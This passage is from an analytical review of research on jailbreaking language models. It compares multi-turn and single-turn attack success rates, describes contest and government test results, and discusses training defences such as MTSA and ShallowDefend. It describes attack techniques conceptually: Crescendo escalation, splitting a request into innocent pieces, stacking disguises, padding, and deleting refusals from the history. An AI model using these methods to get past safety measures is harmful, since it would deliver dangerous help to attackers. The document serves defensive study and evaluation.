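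GAO's investigators continued after refusals and changed their approach, so their attacks were adaptive. But GAO's main findings don't distinguish continuing a conversation from starting a new one, so they don't isolate the effect of conversation. GAO measures effort by time and warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The test adds to Cisco's results, which came from models without the filters that companies add to finished products. GAO's investigators succeeded on all four platforms despite the threat of suspension and whatever filters the platforms had in place.

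### Success per attempt and success per attacker

A low success rate per attempt is compatible with GAO's result because a determined attacker makes many attempts. The table shows how many attempts an attacker would need for a 50%, 70% or 90% chance of at least one success, assuming that attempts are independent and succeed at the rates in Gray Swan's tracker.

| Success rate per attempt | Source of the rate | 50% chance | 70% chance | 90% chance |
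|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | GPT-6.1 Terra, November contest | 231 | 401 | 767 |
| 1.4% | GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical test | 50 | 86 | 164 |
| 2.8% | Contest totals | 25 | 43 | 82 |
| 5.7% | Gemini 4 Neon, chemical test | 12 | 21 | 40 |
| 11.4% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, November contest | 6 | 10 | 20 |

The figures for the lowest rate are approximate, because the published 0.3% is rounded and could be anything from 0.25% to 0.35%. Across that range, an attacker would need between about 200 and 280 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

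An attacker who makes one attempt every two minutes for 12 hours makes 360 attempts. The chance of at least one success is 66% if the success rate per attempt is 0.3%, and over 99% if it is 1.4%. GAO's investigators may have worked faster or slower, but their success does not imply a high success rate per attempt.

The same arithmetic can make human success look steady while models improve. If the success rate per attempt falls from 14% to 1.4%, a tester who sends one message per goal will record a tenfold improvement. For an attacker with 360 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success only falls from nearly 100% to 99.4%. Part of the reported contrast between automated single-turn attacks and human multi-turn attacks could arise this way, even if conversation gave the attacker no advantage.

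Real attacks differ from this calculation partly because a usable plan requires more than one harmful answer. If GAO's investigators had needed ten separate successes, with a 1.4% chance per attempt, they would have made about 710 attempts on average, or nearly 24 hours of work at one attempt every two minutes. But someone who has found a way past the safeguards can usually reuse it, so later successes should come faster than the first.

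Success also depends on the attacker's skill. Suppose experts send a tenth of the messages to a model and succeed with 10% of them, while everyone else succeeds with 0.44%. The overall rate is 1.4%, which implies a 50% chance of at least one success after 50 attempts, but an expert would reach that chance after seven. The contest totals suggest that attackers differ greatly, so the table probably overstates how much work a skilled person would need to do.

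However, the table understates the work an attacker must do when attacks on a goal almost never succeed. Companies can also suspend accounts, which makes each further attempt harder for someone using a public product.

The contest and the covert tests also covered different models and subjects. Several of the models in Gray Swan's newest results, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, came out months after GAO's tests and may be harder to jailbreak than those GAO tested. GAO's scenarios didn't involve chemical or biological weapons, where some developers have concentrated their defences. The arithmetic shows that the two sets of results are compatible, but given these differences, it can't predict what GAO would find if it repeated its tests now.

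A company deciding how to protect a product needs both kinds of measurement. The rate per attempt helps it estimate how many harmful replies to expect in total. At 0.3%, a million attempts would produce about 3,000 successes. The rate per attacker, with a stated limit on time or money, is more useful when the company is worried about one person who won't give up.

### Contest results since 2024

Gray Swan's contests could in principle show whether models are getting harder for people to jailbreak. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that contestants in the first one, in September 2024, could jailbreak models from every developer fairly easily. He said that open-source models from Chinese labs often took only minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever attackers could usually jailbreak them within about a day. Fredrikson said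 that developers have since made their models substantially more robust.

The published rates aren't comparable enough to confirm this. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a month-long contest in which people made 1.8 million prompt injection attacks on AI agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3.3%. That is close to the 2.8% in the tracker's totals, but the earlier contest counted attacks rather than messages and used different models and tasks.

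Gray Swan reports that about 7% of submissions succeeded in another contest, where an attack had to work in several test cases to count. Contestants could see the models' reasoning and the judges' criteria, which presumably helped them. The higher rate under a stricter rule doesn't mean that these models were weaker, because people may submit only the attacks they expect to work.

Human attackers have broken every model in the contests that published results for each one. In March 2026, Gray Swan reported that 464 people had made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models and that no model "came out clean". Those attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, so they are weak evidence of whether people can persuade a model in conversation. In the November contest, some attacks succeeded against even the most resistant model.

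The contestants have changed too. Fredrikson said attacking AI agents requires more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. A contest with fewer casual entrants could have a higher success rate even if every model had improved. Fredrikson still thinks a non-technical undergraduate could become fairly competent without years of experience.

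### From ten minutes to seven hours

The clearest evidence that skilled attackers now have to work harder comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models with their developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after GPT-5's release in August 2025, Davies describes two years of the institute's attacks. His team looks for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods for getting accurate, harmful information from a model over many interactions. By then the team had found a way past the safeguards of every model it had tested, but the time needed varied enormously.

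| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes, for the older model | Over 7 hours, for the newer model |
| Two kinds of request to one model | About 10 minutes, for other harmful requests | About 5 hours, for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The newer model in the first row took roughly 40 times as long to break as the older one. Davies calls time a rough measure. His team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes don't include inventing the attack, but the seven hours probably include a search for a new one. Much of the increase could have come from the developer merely blocking the well-known attack.

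The measure can also understate how much harder the newer model is to break. If the testers had become more skilled by the time they attacked it, breaking it would have taken them more than seven hours with the skills they had six months earlier.

Davies argues that robustness has improved mainly because companies invested in it, and less because models became more capable. He compares models' robustness in a contest run with Gray Swan to their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but the differences were small next to the fortyfold increase in attack time. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found no sign that greater capability by itself made models more resistant to jailbreaks.

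The second row of the table is better evidence for his view, because it concerns one model. The model's general capability was the same throughout, but testers took about 30 times as long on biological misuse as on other harmful subjects. Davies attributes this to the developer's decision to protect a narrow set of subjects. Some subjects may also be harder to get useful answers about, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

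It also helps explain why published accounts of jailbreaking differ. A system card can correctly report strong protection against biological misuse even while someone online shows the same model producing abuse. Averaging over many subjects, as HarmBench does, may hide a large improvement in one of them.

The investment Davies describes includes additional training and separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges in a conversation. An increase in the time needed to break a product therefore does not necessarily mean that safety training has improved. Davies does not say how much of the increase came from training and how much from classifiers.

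Classifiers and refusal training offer much less protection when an attacker can download a model and change it. Davies reports far less progress in that case because the attacker can remove the guardrails. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models also did worst in recent tests of how models behave as autonomous agents.

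Differences between developers remained large in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates that finding a universal jailbreak across all the subjects tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,000. They used a toolkit that automatically combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts, and their announcement doesn't mention conversations, so the result concerns automated attacks rather than people escalating their requests over several turns.

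Whether human success has "stayed high" depends heavily on the time limit. With 30 minutes per model, the length of one session in Scale AI's test, the older model in Davies's first comparison would count as broken and the newer one as safe, so the success rate would fall from 100% to 0%. With GAO's 12 hours, both would count as broken and the rate would stay at 100%. A generous limit can therefore hide a large improvement, and a limit that falls between the times needed to break two models can exaggerate a small one.

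Davies expects attacks to become more complex, since his team has developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress. If attackers and defences improve together, the success rate could stay steady even as both change a lot. To control for changes in the attackers, researchers can have the same people attack old and new models at the same time. Gray Swan already runs contests with more than 20 anonymous models. If it included several generations from each developer, with their original safeguards, and recorded the time and number of messages per goal, it could measure how much harder the newer models are to jailbreak. Assigning some contestants to single messages and others to conversations would also show whether single-turn and multi-turn success rates have changed by different amounts.

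## Why refusals learned from single prompts can fail in a conversation

Training data may explain the gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates. If developers teach refusal with fixed sets of single prompts, models may learn to recognise harm only in that form. The mathematical part of this argument is hard to dispute, but the evidence for its claim about how refusals generalise is mixed.

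### A low average and a high maximum

Let u(h) be the probability that a model gives an unsafe reply when *h* is all the text before it. Training on a fixed set of prompts aims for a low average,

A = Σ D(x) · u(x),

where D(x) is the weight of prompt *x* in the set. The attacker looks for the highest value instead,

W = max u(h), over all *h* in *R*,

where *R* contains every conversation history that the attacker can bring about. The attacker writes only half of each history, but can read the model's replies before choosing the next message.

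Suppose the set has 10,000 equally weighted prompts and the average rate of unsafe replies is 0.1%. A model with this average might fail 0.1% of the time on every prompt, or it might always fail on ten prompts and never on the rest. The highest rate for any single prompt is 0.1% in the first case and 100% in the second. To guarantee from the average alone that no prompt has a rate above 5%, the developer would need an average no higher than 0.0005%, or one unsafe reply in 200,000.

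Even that guarantee covers only the prompts in the set. A conversation history outside the set doesn't affect the average, whatever its rate. The number of possible conversations also grows quickly with each turn. An attacker with ten possible messages at each of five turns can produce 100,000 sequences, and more if the model's replies vary. A training set of 10,000 conversations would include at most a tenth of them.

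Training also affects how a model handles text it has never seen, so unfamiliar conversations aren't necessarily dangerous. But a good score on a fixed test set doesn't show that they are safe. In one group of tests by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the static attack succeeded in none.

The highest success rate among prompts also tends to rise as attackers try more of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of many prompts was to draw out dangerous information, such as how to make a toxic gas. They call the highest of these probabilities the worst-query risk. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their simulated attackers drew prompts at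 random and didn't adapt. An attacker who learns from each reply could find a high-risk prompt much sooner, so these forecasts may underestimate the risk from a skilled attacker in a conversation.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a related result for an idealised model. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved, with a small starting weight α on the bad one. Each sentence of a prompt shifts the weights towards the source more likely to have produced it. If every sentence is *L* times as likely under the bad source, the odds of bad behaviour after *n* sentences are

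α / (1 − α) × Lⁿ.

With α at one in a million and L = 2, 20 sentences bring the odds to about even. As long as α is above zero and the two sources stay distinguishable, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour. Another theorem extends this to conversations in which each message has limited length, under stronger assumptions. But the main result needs only a single long prompt, so the mathematics gives no reason to expect conversations to be more vulnerable than single prompts.

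### Histories that the model did not write

In a conversation, unlike with a single prompt, a model's replies become part of the text it reads next, so retraining the model changes the conversation histories it later responds to. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) points out that common methods of training on human preferences use histories written by an earlier version of the model. The new version may then face conversations unlike any it trained on. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks have a similar limitation as tests, because past models wrote the earlier replies in their conversations.

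Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, put a limit on the resulting error. Let *J* be the total reward that a model earns over a conversation of *H* turns, π the newly trained model and π′ the one that wrote the stored conversations. Then

|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ R_max Σ (H − i) ε_i, for i = 0 to H − 1,

where R_max is the largest reward for one turn and ε_i measures how much the two models' replies differ at turn *i*. The factor H − i appears because a different reply changes the history for all the turns that follow. If ε is the same at every turn, the sum is ε for one turn, 15ε for five and 55ε for ten, so the limit grows roughly with the square of the length.

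This is an upper bound on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller. Wang and colleagues studied ordinary dialogue and found that training a model in live conversations worked better than training it on stored ones. Their theorem doesn't cover attackers, who have a reason to steer a model towards unfamiliar conversation histories.

### A harmful reply that looks harmless inside the model

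The most direct evidence that single-turn training misses something in conversations comes from a model's internal activations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Blake Bullwinkel and ten colleagues at Microsoft compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RR, the circuit-breaker version that Scale AI's testers had attacked. RR's training examples were single requests and replies.

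The researchers first built a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They took 2,400 request-reply pairs from the harmful examples used to train RR and 2,400 from the harmless ones. For each word fragment in a reply, they recorded the activations at one layer of the model, which are 4,096 numbers. They trained the probe to predict which set a fragment came from, and it was right at least 99.7% of the time on fragments held back for testing. That test may have been easy, because the researchers appear to have split the data by fragment, which would put parts of the same reply in both training and testing.

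They then jailbroke RR by hand in five Crescendo conversations. For each one, they kept the final harmful reply unchanged and varied how much of the conversation came before it. The probe usually classed a larger share of the reply as harmful when they included only the last exchange. That share tended to fall as they restored earlier exchanges, often most sharply with the first one. With the whole conversation in place, most of the reply resembled the harmless examples. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the harmful share rose considerably. Since the reply was the same each time, the difference had to come from the text before it.

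This suggests why circuit breakers can fail in conversation. The defence acts when activations resemble those of the harmful examples, and in a Crescendo conversation they may not. In automated tests with ten goals and 20 attempts at each, Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time against the ordinary model and 54.2% against RR, a reduction of only about a sixth. RR's developers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks it hadn't been trained on, although with different goals and judging. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their automated judge's verdicts sometimes didn't match their definition of success, so they did the five detailed cases by hand.

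In a further test, they pasted each conversation's history into one user message. The probe's readings barely changed, and RR still gave a harmful answer in four of the five cases. This is a small version of the pasted-history condition in the matched-budget experiment proposed earlier, and the result suggests that the text matters more than the number of turns. It also implies that RR's weakness isn't confined to conversations, since one long message can contain the same unfamiliar kind of text, although an attacker would still need to get the earlier replies from somewhere.

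Like the defence, the probe learned only from single exchanges. A falling harmful share could therefore mean either that the model represents the reply as harmless or that the probe misclassifies replies that follow a long history. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure the probe measures harmfulness rather than some other difference. Repeating the test with an equally long but unrelated conversation before the harmful reply would help to separate the two explanations for the fall.

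Probes have trouble with unfamiliar formats. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. For example, if a probe averages its scores over the whole input, 20 suspicious fragments among 20,000 barely change the average. Designs that use the highest score handled long inputs better. Jailbreaks and conversations remained only partly solved, even though the training data included some conversations.

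### Combining disguises that fail alone

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026), Shida, Imai and Kansa tested whether GPT-OSS 20B's refusals generalise to new combinations of familiar attacks. They used 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm, and disguised the requests with up to three known techniques, which they say have limited effect on modern models when used alone.

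| Techniques combined | Categories with a success | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Two, depending on the pair | 2, 3 or 5 of 7 | 28.6%, 42.9% or 71.4% |
| Three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The rise from 14.3% to 71.4% is therefore a rise from one category to five. The study doesn't report how many of a category's ten prompts had to work for the category to count as a success. If the categories are independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 10% of the time. Adding the third technique to the best pair did not raise the success rate. The table of combinations gives a separate rate for only one of the three techniques.

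Shida and colleagues say the result supports a 2023 hypothesis that safety training generalises less widely than a model's other abilities. This is plausible, because 20 known techniques can form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, far more than a developer is likely to include in training. But they also suggest that handling several demands at once leaves the model with less capacity to judge safety, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they couldn't check which techniques it included.

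The main test appears to have used single prompts. If its conclusion is right, a fixed training set leaves a model vulnerable to new single messages as well as to conversations. The study also reports a 98.8% failure rate when harmful actions came up during a legitimate task with software tools. That setup is closer to escalation, but the study gives neither the number of trials nor the failure rate without the legitimate task.

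### Length, consistency and acceptable parts

Other explanations for multi-turn success don't depend on static training prompts. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should raise the success rate | What should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned from static prompts | Text unlike the training examples, in one message or several | The number of turns, if training covered similar text |
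| Long text dilutes safety instructions | Any long text around the request, even if harmless and unrelated | Splitting a short text into more turns |
| The model stays consistent with its earlier replies | Earlier compliance on the same subject, with no earlier refusals | Unrelated text of the same length |
| Acceptable answers add up to a harmful whole | Dividing the goal into innocent questions, even in separate conversations | Better recognition of individual harmful messages |

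#### Length

A model bases each reply on all the text before it, so a safety instruction at the start may have less influence as a conversation grows. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might give a helpline number when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates for risks that emerge over time. Both concern people in distress rather than attackers, and the 2025 statement gives no failure rates for long conversations.

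In controlled tests, the effect of length on refusals varied by model. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools and added up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of padding. GPT-4.1 Nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, and GPT-5's stayed very high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. The models also got worse at harmless tasks, so some refusals may have been unrelated to safety.

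In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) varied length and content separately. They sent 15 models single messages based on 100 harmful requests. Some messages stated the request in full, while others contained only pieces of it and ended with a neutral question that required the model to put them together. The table gives the average percentage of safe replies.

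| Form of the request | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100 | 95 |
| Two pieces | 60 | 45 |
| Three linked pieces | 54 | 41 |
| Four pieces with a link left out | 52 | 40 |

On average, added length reduced safety by 5 points for requests stated in full, whereas splitting the request reduced it by 40 to 48 points with no added text. Gemini 3 Flash, however, gave safe replies to only 55% of fully stated requests at 64,000 tokens, and a few models became safer on split requests as length increased. Still, most of the jailbreaks in this literature take ten turns or fewer and are far shorter than 64,000 tokens, so length probably explains little of their success.

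The models were good at reconstructing harmless requests split in the same way, so they seem to have usually inferred the goals of the harmful ones without refusing them. This fits the argument from static prompts well, since ordinary safety tests state the harmful request openly. The weakness can also shrink. When requests were split into two pieces without padding, 27% of GPT-4.1's responses were safe, compared with 77% for GPT-5.1 and 87% for GPT-5.2.

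#### Consistency

Language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text, which is how the Crescendo researchers explained their attack. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency by giving three open models sequences of similar questions, many of them harmful. The models refused about 90% of the time when they had refused the previous question, compared with about 30% to 33% when they had answered it.

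Much of that difference came from the questions. Neighbouring questions were similar, so a model that refused one was likely to refuse the next anyway. Simhi and colleagues compared replies to the same question after different histories, on Llama 3.1 8B only. An earlier refusal raised the chance of another by 17 percentage points on one list of questions and 5 on the other. They didn't test refusals on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, because filters in those services would have interfered.

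Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, also kept the final question fixed. Shuffling the earlier conversation, shortening it or inserting a refusal made models less likely to comply. The effect of shuffling suggests that the order of the text matters as well as its content.

Consistency can therefore help the model or the attacker. A refusal early in a conversation protects the model later, so attackers have a reason to write programs that delete refusals from the history. Early refusals may also make a cautious model look more robust than it is. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* attributes much of Claude Fable 5's apparent resistance against adaptive search to the model declining to engage at all. An attacker who first gets such a model to answer harmless questions might meet less resistance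 than the model's score suggests.

The Microsoft experiments only partly support this explanation. When Bullwinkel and colleagues prevented the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier ones, the probe classified more of the final reply as harmful in some conversations, but the result hardly changed in others. Pasting the earlier replies into a user message made almost no difference. If consistency plays a part, the model seems to follow the pattern of the text, whether or not the format marks the earlier replies as its own.

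#### Acceptable parts

Someone planning a fraud could ask for a polite business letter, a summary of how banks word their security notices, and advice on designing a clear web page. A model could properly answer all three requests. The person would then combine the answers, perhaps from three conversations or three different models, into something harmful.

Teaching a model to recognise harmful requests more accurately wouldn't prevent this, because none of the requests is harmful. The problem lies more in the policy than in the training. The developer has to decide how much suspicion justifies refusing an ordinary question, and a stricter rule will turn away more people with legitimate reasons to ask. A system that reviews whole conversations could catch some cases, but not those spread over several accounts or services.

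Fu and colleagues' split requests differ from attacks made entirely of acceptable answers because the model itself combined the pieces and wrote a harmful answer, which it could have refused to give. Most of the jailbreak tests discussed so far also require at least one reply that is harmful in itself. Attacks without one would usually count as failures in these tests, so they can't explain much of the published gap. They may matter more in actual misuse, which those success rates don't measure.

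### Where the argument from static prompts falls short

A conversation can begin with any single message, so the best multi-turn attack is always at least as strong as the best single-prompt attack. Yet Amazon's Nova models resisted Cisco's conversations better than its single messages, which is possible because a published success rate averages over the goals and attempts of a particular attacker, whose attacks may be far from the best possible. Comparing the best attacks therefore can't predict how large a measured gap will be, or even whether conversations will succeed more often than single prompts.

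The argument implies a positive gap only if safety training covers single prompts much better than conversations. This is true of RR, whose developers published a method that trains on single exchanges, and the difference between its single-turn and Crescendo results is large. Outsiders can't check whether it is true of commercial models. A developer that trained heavily on conversations but neglected disguised single messages could produce a model with the opposite gap, which might explain the results for Amazon's Nova models.

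Results on other models also suggest that a large gap isn't inevitable. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, a conversation history made GPT-4o much more likely to comply with illegal requests but hardly affected Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Either those two models had trained on similar conversations, which would support the argument from static prompts, or their refusals generalised from single prompts better than GPT-4o's did, which would weaken it. To find out which, researchers need to train the same underlying model on different data.

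## Training models on whole conversations

If models are easier to jailbreak over several turns because developers teach refusal with single prompts, training on whole conversations should narrow the gap. Researchers have tried this on small open models and cut multi-turn success rates sharply. The reductions are largest for attacks that resemble the training conversations and smaller for conversations written by people. Some of the trained models also refuse far more harmless requests than before.

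### How MTSA trains an attacker and a target

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker model and a target model against each other, a method they call Multi-Turn Safety Alignment. The attacker is Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The target is either another copy of Zephyr or a Llama 2 model of the same size.

The researchers first taught the attacker to hold adversarial conversations. They sorted existing multi-turn attacks into four strategies, including role play and splitting a request into smaller questions, and generated 400 examples. They kept the 100 that were least alike, which gave the best mix of harmfulness and variety. The attacker also learned to write a private note before each message that assessed the target's last reply and planned the next step. Its attacks were less harmful without these notes.

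Both models then go through three rounds of training. In each round, the attacker pursues 600 harmful goals in conversations of up to five turns. The target also trains on 1,000 harmless prompts, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The target's preference data come from the turns where it gave a harmful reply. For each of these turns, the program collects one or more alternative replies to the same message. In the first round, the target writes the alternative under an added safety instruction, because its replies are seldom safe without one. In later rounds, the program samples more replies without the instruction. The program then continues the conversation to the end from each reply, and a reward model scores the endings for safety and helpfulness. The highest- and lowest-scoring versions form a training pair.

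The update minimises

[ (1/η) · ( log π′(r|s)/π(r|s) − log π′(r*|s)/π(r*|s) ) − (R − R*) ]²,

where *s* is the conversation so far, *r* and *r\** are the two replies, and *R* and *R\** are the scores of the endings they led to. The target is π before the update and π′ after it, and η controls how far it may change.

Suppose the target gives a slightly harmful reply at turn two and the conversation ends with a score of 0.2, while a more careful reply leads to 0.9. With η = 1, the loss reaches zero when the probability of the careful reply relative to the other has roughly doubled (a factor of e^0.7). The target therefore learns which reply to prefer at turn two from what happens later, even if the worst reply would have come at turn five. The attacker trains on pairs of its own messages and is rewarded for drawing out unsafe replies and for variety.

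### What MTSA changed

The table gives results before training and after three rounds. The first three rows are attack success rates in percent, and the last two measure helpfulness, where higher is better.

| Test | Zephyr, before | Zephyr, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA's final attacker, several turns | 74.5 | 23.5 | 50.5 | 24.0 |
| CoSafe, scripted conversations | 41.2 | 18.8 | 39.4 | 15.4 |
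| BeaverTails, single prompts | 24.5 | 11.5 | 21.5 | 10.4 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.76 | 6.78 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
| AlpacaEval, everyday requests | 78.4 | 77.5 | 71.4 | 70.2 |

The difference between the first and third rows shrank from 50 points to 12 on Zephyr and from 29 to about 14 on Llama 2, while helpfulness hardly changed. The two tests use different requests, so this difference isn't a clean measure of the gap, but it moved in the predicted direction.

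The first row is weak evidence of generalisation, because the target had trained against earlier versions of the same attacker. The training and test goals may also overlap. AdvBench, which contains 520 requests, supplied 317 of the training goals and all 200 test goals. These total 517, so the two sets could be separate, but the paper doesn't state that they are.

Guo and colleagues also tested Zephyr with two multi-turn attacks that weren't used in its training. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and RedQueen's from 57.5% to 19.5%. This is much better evidence, although the paper lists both among the existing attacks that inspired the team's four strategies. The team did not train a new attacker against the finished model. SEMA-Auto used that kind of training to regain much of the lost success rate on OpenAI's newer models.

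The judge, GPT-4o, scored replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. In one conversation that the paper gives as an example of a successful defence, the trained model twice declines to endorse data theft and then outlines how criminals carry it out. The judge gave these replies a 2 and a 3. Some of the improvement may therefore come from partial answers replacing full ones.

### Tests with attacks left out of training

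In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write two short lines before each reply: an assessment of the user's intent and a decision, either COMPLY or REFUSE. The researchers built each training conversation from a harmful goal or an ordinary dialogue, so they knew the right decision in advance. The model earns a reward of 1 if its last decision is right and it goes on to write a reply, and 0 otherwise. This version needs no judge, but a second version uses one and lets the model redirect the user safely instead of refusing.

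The attacker's messages follow a script, but the target writes new replies each time, so the conversation histories used in training contain its own current output. Half of the conversations are harmful, and these use five kinds of attack, including Crescendo and SEMA, with goals from AdvBench.

Ma and colleagues also trained models on the same conversations with MTSA's objective, but without MTSA's evolving attacker. The table shows attack success rates in percent for untrained models, models trained with that objective, and models trained with the version of ShallowDefend that has no judge.

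| Test conversations | New to the model | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | MTSA objective | ShallowDefend | Qwen3 8B, untrained | MTSA objective | ShallowDefend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Goals | 45.5 | 38.4 | 1.2 | 50.8 | 20.9 | 2.9 |
| HarmBench | Source of goals | 37.5 | 28.4 | 0.5 | 47.5 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| MultiBreak | Attacks | 40.2 | 21.0 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 14.2 | 2.4 |
| CoSafe | Attacks | 15.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 17.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
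| MHJ, written by people | Attacks | 62.0 | 52.9 | 41.5 | 77.7 | 29.1 | 24.8 |

ShallowDefend stopped nearly all familiar attacks on new goals, and it did almost as well on MultiBreak and CoSafe. Conversations written by Scale AI's testers kept about two thirds of their original success rate on Llama and a third on Qwen. The version with a judge did better on Llama, at 28.9%, and worse on Qwen, at 36.9%.

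Even these human conversations partly resembled the training data, because two of the five training attacks are tactics from Scale AI's own list. Several of the researchers had also built both MultiBreak and SEMA, so those attacks may resemble each other. Above all, the tests replay fixed messages, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt.

X-Boundary, another defence in the same comparison, changes how a model represents harmful text internally. On Llama, it cut the attack success rate on AdvBench to 2.1%, about as low as ShallowDefend did, but the human conversations still succeeded 48.0% of the time. A developer who tested only familiar attacks would have seen almost no difference between the two defences.

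Training also accounted for only part of the improvement. Instructing the untrained models to write the two lines lowered the average success rate over the five tests from 40.1% to 33.7% on Llama and from 53.9% to 28.2% on Qwen. Training lowered it further, to 9.6% and 6.6%. On Qwen, the instruction accounted for more than half of the total reduction. It makes the model think briefly before it answers, much as reasoning did for Grok 4.1 Fast in Cisco's test.

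The studies disagree about which turns to train on. Guo and colleagues argue that training only on the last turn generalises badly, whereas Ma and colleagues reward only the last turn and found that spreading the reward over every turn made the model less safe. He and colleagues offer a possible way to reconcile the two. They identified the earlier turns that had contributed to a jailbreak and trained the model on safer replies to those turns as well as to the final request. This reduced both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreak success more than training without the earlier turns did. Training on earlier turns may therefore help only if the developer can identify which ones contributed to the jailbreak.

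*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) describes training with attackers that spread a harmful request over several turns and reuse the target's own wording. On conversations kept out of training, the attack success rate fell from 17.0% to 7.7% on a Qwen model and from 63.0% to 48.5% on a Gemma model. In these tests, the trained defender faced the untrained attacker, so the results don't show how it would cope with an attacker that had also improved.

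### How far single-message training carries over

Training on single messages also makes models harder to jailbreak in conversation, which complicates the case against static prompts. *DACE* (2026) reports an attacker and a defender trained against each other using only single messages. The attacker's success rate against the defender of the same round stayed between 1.6% and 3.4%. A multi-turn attack that was not among the training strategies still succeeded 79.1% of the time, down from 94.9% before the training.

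Li, Li and colleagues (2026) got further with static data in *TRACE*. They trained five open models on single harmful requests, each paired with a safe and an unsafe reply. Their method gives more weight to words that lead towards a refusal and suppresses the parts of the unsafe reply that the model has become most inclined to write. Across seven multi-turn attacks, the average success rate was 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for earlier training methods. Scores on two general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by at most 1.23 points. Resistance to multi-turn attacks therefore seems to depend on how a model learns from single prompts, as well as on whether the data contain conversations.

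The MTSA study comes closest to directly comparing single-message and conversation data. Guo and colleagues also trained Zephyr with MART, an alternating method that they describe as limited to single exchanges. CoSafe's success rate fell from 41.2% to 26.8% with MART and to 18.8% with MTSA, so MART achieved nearly two thirds of MTSA's reduction. Because the two methods also learn from their data differently, a clean test would use one training method and one list of goals, and change only whether the examples are single messages or conversations.

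An attacker that adapts during training can still produce a narrow set of examples. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained defenders against single-turn attackers that kept learning. Training against the stronger attacker reduced attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, from 85.9% to 21.2%, but on a set of well-known role-play jailbreaks it reduced success only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The attacker had settled on a few ways of framing its requests, and the researchers suspect that this left the defender unprepared for others. If so, the defender had trained on something close to a fixed set of examples.

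More rounds of training can help. In *CHASE* (2026), one round reduced the average harm score by 43% on five attacks left out of training, and three rounds reduced it by 76%. The adaptive attack PAIR remained the hardest to stop.

### Filters that read the whole conversation

A developer can also lower an attack's success rate against a product by adding a filter and leaving the model unchanged. If an attack succeeds on the model 40% of the time and the filter blocks nine in ten of the harmful replies, the attack succeeds against the product 4% of the time. Outside testers would find it hard to distinguish this product from one that has no filter but uses a retrained model on which the attack succeeds 4% of the time.

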